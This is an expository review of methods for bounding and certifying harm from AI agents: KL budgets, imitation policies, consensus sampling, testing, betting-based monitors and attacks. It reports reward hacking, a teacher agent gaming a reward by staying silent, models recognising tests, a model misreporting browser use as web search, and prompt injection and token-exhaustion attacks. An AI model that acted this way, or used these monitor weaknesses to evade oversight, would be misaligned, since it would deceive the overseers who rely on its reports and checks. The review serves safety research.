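Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, also cap how much more likely a new policy can be than a safe policy to take any action. They set the cap using records of the safe policy's actions and losses rather than the worst case. An action that the new policy would take three times as often counts three times in the estimated loss. Their method starts near the safe policy and loosens the cap only while a cautious estimate of the loss stays within the user's limit, because choosing the boldest policy that looks safe would favor policies whose losses were underestimated. When the agent runs, the method discards some of its proposed actions at random so that the rest respect the cap.

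In tests on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit even improved the results, because the system wasted fewer trials on infeasible designs. The guarantee covers expected loss and holds only if losses have a known maximum and the environment does not change. It is also of little use for catastrophes, because the cautious estimate allows for the next case being as bad as possible. As a result, 1,000 records cannot support a limit below about 0.1%, even if none of them contains a loss.

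### A budget for KL divergence

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning commonly limit an average difference instead of capping every action. The usual measure is relative entropy, or KL divergence:

KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/τ(x)),

where x runs over everything the agent might do. The unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and infinite if the agent might do something that the trusted policy never does.

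The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the divergence over a whole run therefore equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step. A ledger can subtract each step's divergence from a fixed budget, as it would with harm.

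The total limits how likely any event can become. Suppose an event has probability p under the trusted policy and P under the agent. Sorting all runs into those with the event and those without it cannot increase the divergence, so a budget of B nats implies

P ln(P/p) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P)/(1 − p)) ≤ B.

With B = 1 and p = one in a million, P can be as high as 9.5%, which is 95,000 times p. The left side is then about 1.09 − 0.09 = 1. P can rise this far on a budget of one nat because the agent can behave like the trusted policy in nine runs out of ten and use almost the whole budget on the tenth.

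A limit on each action gives even less protection. At 0.01 nats per action, an agent can use 1 nat in 100 actions and 13.8 nats in about 1,380. That is enough to make the one-in-a-million event certain, because ln(1,000,000) is about 13.8.

### Rare, very costly events

The table compares two KL budgets with a quantiliser's cap. Each entry is the highest probability that an event can reach.

| Probability under the trusted policy | Cap of 10 times | KL budget of 0.1 nats | KL budget of 1 nat |
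|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 1% | 3.7% | 22% |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| One in a billion | 0.000001% | 0.7% | 5.9% |

With a KL budget, choosing a trusted policy that is 1,000 times safer barely lowers the limit on expected harm. If the one-in-a-million event costs 1 billion euros, the trusted policy's expected harm from it is 1,000 euros. The cap keeps the agent's expected harm below 10,000 euros, but a KL budget of 1 nat allows 95 million euros. To guarantee the same factor of 10, the KL budget would have to be about 0.000014 nats.

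If harm has no maximum, a KL budget may not limit expected harm at all. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that an arbitrarily small KL divergence from such a distribution can raise its mean as high as one likes. The paper is about errors in rewards, but the theorem applies equally to harm.

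Suppose that, under the trusted policy, the chance of more than x euros of harm is 1/x² for any x above 1, which makes the mean 2 euros. Raising the chance of more than a million euros of harm to 0.1% requires a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats from the trusted policy, but raises the mean to about 2,000 euros. Raising the chance of more than a billion euros of harm to one in a million has about the same effect on the mean and requires only about 0.00003 nats. Capping the probability ratio between the new policy and the trusted one at 10 would keep the mean at or below 20 euros. If harm under the trusted policy instead followed a light-tailed exponential distribution with the same mean, a divergence of 0.02 nats could raise the mean only to about 2.4 euros.

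A KL budget works much better against behavior that the trusted policy would almost never produce. Kwa and colleagues searched for text that would get an extreme score from a reward model, a program that rates a language model's answers. The best text they found was so unlikely that producing it 1% of the time would use 13.35 nats of the budget. The reward models they examined also seemed to have light tails, but this is weak evidence about the harm an agent can do through its tools.

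Another common measure, total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. With a 1% limit on this distance, a catastrophe that the trusted policy never causes could still happen in up to 1% of runs. Under any finite KL budget, an event that is impossible for the trusted policy stays impossible.

### How much usefulness remains

Developers often train a model to maximize reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the original policy. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that, if cheating and honest answers earn the same reward, cheating makes up the same share of accepted answers under this policy as under the original.

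Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 19% of attempts, cheats successfully in 1% and fails in 80%. Cheating makes up 5% of the accepted answers, so even if training eliminates the failures, the model cheats at most 5% of the time. That is five times the original rate, the same as for a quantiliser with q = 0.2. The proof treats each prompt separately, but a real network shares what it learns across prompts, which can suppress or amplify cheating. If cheating receives more reward than honest work, the share of cheating grows as λ shrinks.

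A penalty for departing from a safe policy's usual situations may have no setting that stops cheating and still allows real improvement. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests this in four small grid worlds, comparing a safe policy, one that exploits a faulty reward and one trained on the true reward. In one world, no setting ranked the policy trained on the true reward first in any of ten training runs. In another, some setting did so in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on how the test measured distance and how the policies chose actions.

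A weak trusted policy makes this trade-off worse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that staying close to a weak policy limits performance, while loosening the limit lets the agent exploit errors in the reward. Moving far from the starting policy is not harmful in itself. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes language models that did so and still gave good answers, because their reward model was designed to score unfamiliar answers conservatively.

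### When the trusted policy is a learned imitation

Because nobody can write down the probabilities of a careful human's actions, in practice an agent stays close to a model trained to imitate humans. Cohen and colleagues show that using the model in place of the human can remove the protection against harm.

One reason is that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so two policies can both be close to a third and still be infinitely far from each other. Suppose a human never deletes a live database, but the imitator gives this a probability of 1% because its data do not rule it out. Training reduces the divergence of the human from the imitator, which here is only 0.01 nats. An agent allowed to diverge from the imitator by 1 nat can then delete the database 36% of the time. If its divergence from the human were limited to any finite amount instead, it could never delete the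 database.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable theory of how the human acts and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One such theory is that the human acts normally until some event first happens, then does whatever maximises the agent's reward. No observation can count against this theory until the event happens. The same is true of the similar theories that make the Golden Handcuffs agent cautious, but here the reward-seeking agent can exploit the theory.

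If the change of behavior takes 20 extra bits to describe, the imitator gives it a weight of roughly one in a million. The agent can then wait for the event and switch to near-maximal reward with a total divergence of about 20 bits (14 nats), however long it runs afterwards. This is dangerous if the reward is flawed and the surest way to maximise it is to take control of it. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. As the training data grows, the divergence budget that would still prevent the switch grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

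Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open-weight language model from 2023. The agent played a teacher, and Mixtral played the student. A separate program rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The agent could depart from Mixtral's predictions by a total of 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments).

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silent replies, after which Mixtral also predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent tried the same thing with moderate success. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the average divergence per token was lower, but silence was about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent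 with 20. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the original model's transcripts to those of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and to those of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can make an event certain only if the imitator gives it a probability of at least one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from Mixtral. That is a guess about the training data, since nobody can measure the distance directly. The experiment does show an agent using a single departure to change everything that follows, but it used only a few training runs, and the researchers say that both the model and the training were too weak to test the full theorem.

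### A more cautious imitation

Their solution is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible theory gives it. It selects the plausible theories by the same rule as Bengio and colleagues' guardrail. If three theories give a deletion probabilities of 2%, 0.1% and zero, the imitator uses zero, and the agent cannot perform the deletion under any finite budget. As long as the true theory is among those selected, the agent is at least as close to the human as it is to the imitator, so the budget again limits the agent's distance from the human.

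These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a human for help with the remaining probability. The probability of asking tends to zero, but the number of requests can still grow without limit. Nobody has a practical way to compute this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to recommend this without a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant theories.

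Ebtekar and Cohen's later Golden Handcuffs agent drops the requirement to stay close to a human. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that a system that only imitates humans probably does not threaten human extinction. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, in which the danger comes from an optimiser that seeks out the imitator's errors.

### Several models, not all of them safe

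An owner may have several models and not know which to trust. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a method that works if at least s of k models are safe. It draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability that each of the k models gives to that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. After R rejections, it gives no answer.

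For every possible set of harmful answers, the method's risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. Suppose two models each give a harmful answer a probability of one in a million, and a malicious third model always gives that answer. With s = 2, the method has a one-in-a-million chance of giving this answer in any one round. With R = 10, the total risk is at most ten in a million.

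However, safe models may rarely agree closely enough for the method to produce an answer. If a round has a 10% chance of producing an accepted answer, the method gives no answer 35% of the time with R = 10 and 0.5% of the time with R = 50, but the larger R also allows five times the risk. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that always answers. This version uses the record of rejected samples to identify and exclude unsafe models, and assumes that safe models outnumber unsafe ones.

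Kalai and colleagues also expect their method to work less well against jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training) than against a backdoor planted in one model, because some jailbreaks work on many models. Their bound applies to one prompt at a time, so it does not cover harm that builds up over several interactions. With R = 10, a single answer can leak at most about 3.5 bits of secret information, but 37 answers could leak nearly all of a 128-bit encryption key.

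## What testing and monitoring can certify

Allowances, prices for harm and the claim that a trusted policy is safe all depend on figures estimated from data. When the permitted risk is very small, estimating them takes a great deal of data.

### How many clean trials a limit needs

The simplest evidence is a test in which nothing goes wrong. If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence rules out every p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest p that remains is

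p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

A thousand clean trials support a limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. To keep the total risk below 1% over 10,000 actions, the risk per action must be no more than about one in a million, and supporting that figure takes about 3 million clean trials. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so the tester needs about 4.7 million trials with no second failure.

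To certify a total risk of at most 1%, the test has to be about 300 times as long as the run it covers, so no finite test of this kind can certify an endless run. Even a million clean actions, about as many as Anthropic sampled from its public API, would support a limit no lower than 3% on the total risk over the next 10,000 actions.

A trial can also be a whole run. If 299 runs of 10,000 actions each all go well, the risk that a run goes badly is below 1% with 95% confidence. This takes the same 3 million actions, but actions within a run may depend on one another in any way, so the tester no longer needs a conditionally valid risk figure for each action. The runs themselves must still be independent of one another and resemble the real one.

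Results from short runs do not extend to long ones without further assumptions. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out that a failure rate measured at one step limit is not a risk per attempt. Suppose 5% of runs break a rule within 100 steps. If the risk is the same at every step, about 40% of runs will break it within 1,000 steps, but if all the risk is in the first few steps, the figure stays at 5%.

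### Average harm and the largest possible loss

A limit on how often harm happens limits the average harm only if the worst possible loss is also known. If 3 million trials without harm put an action's risk of doing any harm below one in a million, and the worst possible loss is 1 million euros, the average harm is below 1 euro per action.

A larger sample does not remove this problem. Suppose a proposed limit on an agent's mean harm per action is U euros. A second agent behaves identically, except that each action has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing 2U billion euros of harm. Its mean harm is at least 2U, but a test of 3 million actions has only a 0.3% chance of including such a loss, so the two agents nearly always produce the same data. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) traces the general result to a 1956 theorem by Bahadur and Savage.

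Because harm is never negative, samples alone can establish a lower limit on the average harm an agent does, but not an upper limit. Gat (2008), in *A rigorous lower confidence bound for the expectation*, constructs such lower limits for the mean of a positive quantity and notes that upper limits require further assumptions.

*Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) lists the usual assumptions: a known maximum, a known variance or a condition on the tail of the distribution. For rare disasters, the variance is as hard to estimate as the mean, so a known maximum is usually the most practical choice. The maximum has to come from outside the data, for example from a harm budget. If a ledger with correct charges limits every run to 1,000 euros of harm, 299 harmless runs are enough to conclude that the mean harm is below 10 euros per run.

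### Clean sheets

Testing a task in pieces can take far less data than testing it whole. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study the risk that an agent completes a dangerous task with many steps, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Evaluators divide the task into milestones, start the agent just before each one, and let it try several times. If every try fails, which is the safe outcome, the result is called a clean sheet.

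The main example has four milestones with ten failed attempts at each, a record that two Gemini 1.0 models produced in a 2024 evaluation. At 97.5% confidence, ten failures at a single milestone still allow a success rate of up to 31%. But the four rates can't all be that high, because 40 failures would then be extremely unlikely. The chance of passing all four milestones in a row is highest, given the whole record, when the success rate is 8.8% at each, which gives 0.088^4, or about 0.006%. Establishing the same upper bound with complete runs would take about 61,000 runs, all of them failures.

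The number of attempts (tries at a single milestone) that this record can cover depends on how much progress a failure erases. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, it has to pass four milestones in a row. Such a streak can begin at B − 3 points in B attempts, so the risk is at most (B − 3) × 0.006%, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185. The first calculation is slightly too strict, probably because it ignores that a new streak can begin only after the previous one has failed.

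If the agent instead keeps every milestone it has passed, any four successes are enough, even if they aren't in a row. Four successes can fall among ten attempts in 210 ways, and only seven of those put them in a row. The worst-case risk is 0.8% after ten attempts and 1.2% after eleven, so the same clean test record supports a 1% limit for only ten attempts.

Whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure matters more as the number of attempts grows. While the risk is small, doubling the attempts roughly doubles it if failures erase all progress, but can multiply it by nearly 16 if they erase none. To certify a risk of one in 10,000 over a million attempts, evaluators need about 1,200 failed tries in the first case and 16 million in the second. An agent that can save files and notes is probably closer to the second case.

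The calculation multiplies success rates, so it needs conditional validity, meaning that the agent's chance of passing a milestone must be no higher than in the test, whatever has happened before. Suppose a hidden condition holds in 8% of runs, and the agent passes all four milestones when it holds and none otherwise. Each milestone then has a success rate of 8%, which is consistent with a test that recorded no successes. The chance of completing the whole task is also 8%, but multiplying the four rates gives 0.08^4, or about 0.004%.

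The test does not check this premise or whether the prepared starting points resemble the situations an agent would reach by itself. An agent might also skip a milestone, find another route or improve with practice. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work that found milestone tests can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

Models can also often tell tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 classified transcripts as tests or ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each type of standard evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the measured risk can be wrong however many trials the tester runs.

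### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI make tests more realistic by starting from real conversations with an earlier model. They remove the last answer, have the new model write a replacement, and count how often it misbehaves. They use this rate to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release. Across 20 kinds of misbehavior and three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

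The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was in how often it would use the browser as a calculator and misrepresent this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If every allowance in a ledger were too low by that factor, a supposed limit of 1% would permit a risk of up to 21%.

For agents, the simulation also has to imitate the tools, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test should predict. Williams and colleagues gave another model access to the original code and records of earlier calls, and had it simulate the tools' responses. A GPT-5.4-based judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the code and records, the judge made this mistake 11.6% of the time.

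Simulations usually miss very rare failures. A catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Importance sampling deliberately makes such failures more frequent, then corrects the estimate for that increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) alters a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. The paper then weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

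Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model once in ten. Each harmful answer from the altered model counts, on average, as 1/1,000 of a failure. In 500 tries, the altered model gives about 50 harmful answers, which count as 0.05 failures. Dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of one in 10,000. Without the alteration, 500 tries would probably show no failures. In the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition.

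Angell and colleagues also showed how much a single test can miss. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When the model gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it complied at least once with 74%. An agent that retries a task many times might similarly do something that a single test did not reveal. Harmless rephrasings could also change the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude.

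*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which finds rare failures in stages and needs no access to the model's internals. It starts with random prompts and keeps those with the worst results. It then generates variations that are at least as bad, keeps the worst of these, and repeats. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach behavior with a probability of one in 1,000. As few as 200 answers were enough to estimate the chance of extremely long responses. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

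Forecasts can also extrapolate from near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability p that a query produces the unwanted behavior, even if that behavior never appears in the test. It finds that −ln p for the riskiest query tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If −ln p is 16 for the riskiest of 100 queries and 8 for the riskiest of 1,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries is 2. The riskiest query's probability of producing the behavior is then about one in 9 million for 100 queries, one in 3,000 for 1,000 queries, and one in 7 for 100,000 queries.

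Jones and colleagues' method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, its forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The forecast was too low 34% of the time. They assume that test queries and later queries come from the same source, and note that real adversaries may adapt.

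The forecast can fail even if the source stays the same. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to real prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. One cause is that some dangerous prompts are too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment. If one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably include none, while a deployment of ten billion will include about 100.

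No forecaster can predict a model's risk on rare prompts if ordinary prompts carry no information about them. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model so that its risk on common inputs predicts its risk on rare ones. In a game where a model must keep a password secret and in a grid world with rare traps, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. The training set presumably has to include the rare inputs, so the forecast could still miss a danger that nobody has thought of. Such forecasts can help set priorities or choose a first estimate for an allowance, but an extrapolation does not give the error probability that a certificate needs.

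### Monitoring by betting

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that a one-time certificate cannot cover behavior that changes afterwards. Monitoring keeps collecting evidence while the agent works. The most flexible methods treat monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that the agent is safe. If the claim is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large profit is evidence that the claim is false. Statisticians call the bettor's running wealth an e-process.

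Suppose the claim is that at most 1% of episodes end in an incident, and the monitor starts with 1 euro and bets on a rate of 10%. Each incident multiplies its wealth by 0.10/0.01 = 10, and each clean episode multiplies it by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.909. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.909 = 1, and if the rate is lower, so is the average. So if the claim is true, the wealth is a supermartingale, and by Ville's inequality its chance of ever reaching 20 euros is at most 1/20.

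The monitor sounds the alarm when its wealth reaches 20. Its wealth starts at 1, rises to 10 after an incident, falls to 6.2 after five clean episodes and rises to 62 after another incident, which triggers the alarm. If the risk of an incident in each episode, given the history, never exceeds 1%, the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is at most 5%. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) gives a guarantee of this form for deployed models.

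Confidence intervals need to hold at every check because people look at results repeatedly. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) simulated 200 streams of up to 3,000 episodes and recalculated the estimated success rate after every episode. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the streams. Intervals based on betting did so in 99.5%, but were wider.

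The 5% limit applies only to false alarms, not to harm or missed alarms. In the example, the monitor's wealth tends to shrink if the true incident rate is below about 4%, so it may never sound the alarm at 3%, which is three times the permitted rate. Splitting the starting euro among bets on several rates, such as 2%, 5% and 10%, makes the monitor more sensitive to small increases, but each bet starts with less money and takes longer to reach the alarm level.

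A long clean record can also delay the alarm. After 100 clean episodes, the monitor has only 0.00007 euros left, so it takes six incidents in a row to trigger the alarm instead of two. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a remedy, which is to start a new one-euro bet at every step and add up the wealth from all the bets. This weakens the guarantee, because an endless supply of new money will eventually cause a false alarm. With an alarm level of 10,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 10,000 steps.

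The alarm always comes after the harm that triggers it. If the incident rate is 10% from the start, the monitor in the example takes between 21 and 37 episodes on average to reach the alarm threshold of 20, and the agent causes two to four incidents in that time. An owner can reserve part of a harm budget for these incidents. For a catastrophe, even one incident is too many, so the monitor has to watch for a milder event that tends to come first, such as a blocked attempt to delete data. Somebody then has to establish that the catastrophe won't happen without such warnings.

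Monitors can also work within a single run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor that scores every step and compares how likely the scores so far would be in a failed run versus a successful one. If the two probabilities are exact, their ratio is an e-process. In practice, the monitor estimates them from earlier runs, so its limit on false alarms holds only with high probability over the choice of those runs.

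### Scarce labels and biased judges

The betting example assumes that somebody knows after each episode whether an incident occurred, but often a person has to check. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, proves that limited checking adds a delay that no schedule based on past checks can avoid. With the rates from the example and an alarm level of 10,000, collecting enough evidence takes about 64 episodes even if someone checks them all. If people check only 1% of episodes while all seems well, the worst-case delay rises by roughly 100 episodes, because the change may come just after a check.

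A monitor can shorten this wait by checking more often when the inputs look unusual, as long as only the checked outcomes can trigger the alarm. Unusual inputs aren't always harmful. In one of Cao's tests, a model built on Californian income data was used in Washington, DC and South Dakota, where the inputs had changed by similarly large amounts. Its error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC but rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. With this kind of monitor, a harmless change in the inputs can mean that people have to check nearly everything.

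Using a language model as the judge is cheaper, but its mistakes can depend on what the agent does. In an earlier analysis cited by Ameur and colleagues, three judges of web agents recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. A correction based on one average error rate will therefore be wrong for an agent whose runs are unusually long. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, such a correction was off by up to 24.5 percentage points.

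People can remove the judge's bias by checking a random sample of episodes. Suppose the judge finds 200 incidents in 10,000 episodes, and people check a random tenth of the episodes. If they find five incidents that the judge missed and one that it reported falsely, the judge undercounted by four in the sample, or about 40 in the whole set, so the corrected total is about 240. This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided that the people are right and the sample is random. Ameur and colleagues' version of this method kept the bias below 0.3 percentage points. Their betting intervals also require a stable success rate, which an update to the agent can change.

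### When the agent changes

Three million clean trials of one version do not certify the next one, but some of the old evidence may still be usable. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out how much by replaying recorded runs up to the first step where the new system would have acted differently. If the new system would have acted the same way throughout, the recorded outcome still counts. If the change would have stopped the agent, only the harm before the stop counts. If the agent would have taken a different action and continued, the log does not show what would have happened next.

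In the paper's simplest example, a monitor gives four steps risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A new rule that stops the agent at any score above 0.94 would end the run at the third step. If the log records only that harm occurred at some point, nobody can tell whether the rule would have prevented it. In the experiments, leaving out the time of the harm made the limit that the data could support up to 2.5 times as high.

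Rules that block a step but let the agent try again are harder to assess, because logs recorded before the rule contain no blocked steps. A log of 7,200 episodes was not enough to decide whether to adopt either of two such rules. Zhao and colleagues restored the saved state just before each step the rule would have blocked and ran only the rest of those episodes. This led to the same decisions as a live test and took half as many calls to the agent. The method assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent does not adjust its behavior in advance. When they told the agent about the new rule, the old records no longer predicted its behavior. Old records also fail to predict a new model's behavior wherever it departs from the recorded actions.

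### Acting only when certified

An operator can hold back an agent's output until the evidence supports releasing it, rather than waiting for an alarm. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a monitor that starts from the claim that the error rate is too high and allows the system to act only after a betting test has accumulated enough evidence against that claim.

A monitor can test the claim that the incident rate is at least 10% by betting that it is 1%. The monitor multiplies its wealth by 1.1 after each clean episode and divides it by ten after each incident, so its wealth reaches 20 after 32 clean episodes. A fixed-length test needs 29, so being able to check the result after every episode requires three more.

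In Khosravi and Huo's main example, a hospital's model answers clinical questions, and at most 5% of released answers may fail an automatic check of doses, drug conflicts and citations. The model gives each answer a confidence score. The monitor runs a separate bet for each of 15 possible cut-offs and uses the most permissive cut-off it has certified. If it has certified none, it releases nothing. The check also covers answers the monitor holds back, so evidence can accumulate before the first release. The monitor could not gather evidence this way for an action whose harm shows only after the agent has taken it.

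With high probability, the share of released answers that fail the check stays below 5% plus a margin that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number released. This guarantee holds at all times, even if the model keeps learning, provided that the model's error rates drift only slowly and its more confident answers are more reliable. In the experiments, which included 10,300 rounds with models that learned as they worked, the method was the only one of ten that met its guarantee and released answers in every setting.

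The limit applies to the share of released answers that fail the check, not to the number that fail or the harm they cause. A hospital that releases 100,000 answers may release about 5,000 that fail.

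## Inputs chosen to break the assumptions

Tests and monitoring measure how an agent behaves on the inputs it happens to receive. Someone who wants the agent to do harm will choose different ones. A certificate still holds against these inputs if its proof covers every input, but often fails if the proof covers only typical ones.

### Every input or typical inputs

An amortised bound holds against any attacker as long as its inequality holds for every input. In the record example, even an attacker who chooses all 1,000 actions cannot exceed the limit of 5,000 euros. Knowing the code and the whole history doesn't help the attacker, because the proof doesn't rely on keeping anything secret.

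The bound fails if the designer based the charge on ordinary work. Suppose one change in 1,000 concerns a bank account number and costs 4,000 euros to put right, while the others cost 4 euros. The average exposure is about 8 euros per change, so with 1 euro of immediate harm each, 1,000 ordinary changes do about 9,000 euros of harm. If an attacker submits 1,000 changes that all concern bank account numbers, the harm is about 4 million euros. The rate of one in 1,000 was only what customers usually ask for, and the system didn't enforce it.

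### Fixed and adaptive adversaries

Computer scientists know this problem from hash tables, which store items in numbered slots. A hash function calculates an item's slot from its key, such as a customer's name. Items that land in the same slot form a list, which the program searches from the front. Finding each of 1,000 items once takes about 1,500 steps in total if they are spread at random over 1,000 slots, but 500,500 steps if they all land in one slot.

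An attacker who knows the hash function can look for keys that share a slot, so a common defence is to choose the function at random and keep it secret. If the attacker fixes all the keys in advance, the average of 1,500 steps then holds for any set of keys, because the randomness comes from the program, not the data.

An adaptive adversary, who chooses each input after seeing what the system has done so far, may be able to work out the secret, for example from how long the system takes to answer. Chakraborty, Saia and Young (2023) warn of such leaks in *Defending Hash Tables from Subterfuge with Depth Charge* and add that one compromised machine can reveal the secret. They report that a server dropped more than 70% of its queries in the first published attack on hash tables.

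Systems that learn from data can have the same weakness. Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng (2023), in *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes*, attacked ALEX, a database index that uses simple statistical models to predict where a record is. The insertions they chose made up at most 10% of the workload but slowed ALEX by a factor of up to 1,641. In another attack, a few hundred insertions used up all the computer's memory.

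The memory attack exploits a safeguard that ALEX's designers meant for rare cases. When part of the index becomes very slow, ALEX splits it in two. But no split can separate copies of the same key, so an attacker who inserts many copies can control how often ALEX splits and make its tables grow exponentially.

### Hostile content and needless tool calls

Agents read web pages, emails, documents and tool outputs, and strangers write much of this text. An attacker who controls some of it can break the assumptions behind a certificate without changing the agent's code.

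Hostile content can make a rare, costly action common. If an agent normally issues one refund per 500 messages, its average loss per message is small until somebody learns which messages lead to refunds. A parent agent that activates only its risky branches has the same effect, but here an outsider chooses. A single planted instruction can also steer many agents at once, as in the AgentDojo runs with shared triggers.

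Hostile content can also make the measured potential wrong. Suppose a false message convinces the agent that 500 record changes have passed review, and the ledger relies on the agent's report. The recorded potential drops from 2,000 euros to zero, but the exposure has not changed. In *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a trusted host guards against false reports of progress by checking the business records directly. It does not accept a tool's reply as evidence that a step is complete.

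An agent can do its task correctly and still do harm by using far more tokens and energy than the task needs. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) changed only the text that a tool server shows to agents, which led the agents to make long chains of needless calls before they got the normal result. The researchers tested six models on two sets of simple tasks. In the worst case, Mistral Large wrote 57,255 tokens per task instead of 87, or 658 times as many. The smallest increase was by a factor of 66. Energy use rose by factors of about 100 to 560.

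Most tasks still succeeded. On one set, the attack worked and Llama 3.3 still solved the task in 96.2% of cases, compared with a normal success rate of 98.1%. Monitors for suspicious or unsafe behavior flagged less than 3% of the attacked runs, since the text was harmless and the only damage was the cost. Tasks averaged 57,000 to 90,000 tokens despite a cap of 16,384 tokens per answer, because each task used several answers. At 10 euros per million tokens, 10,000 tasks a day would cost about 5,700 euros in the worst case instead of 9 euros.

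The factor of 658 is large partly because the normal task was short. Chen and colleagues tested longer tasks, mostly in customer service, and counted the tokens the agent read as well as those it wrote. Without a defence, the agent used about 179,000 tokens per task in normal conditions. This rose to 913,000 with oversized tool replies, 275,000 when hostile text accumulated in its context, and 218,000 when tools repeatedly returned false timeout errors.

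### One attempt and 200 attempts

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. Developers now publish success rates for these attacks in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat compares figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

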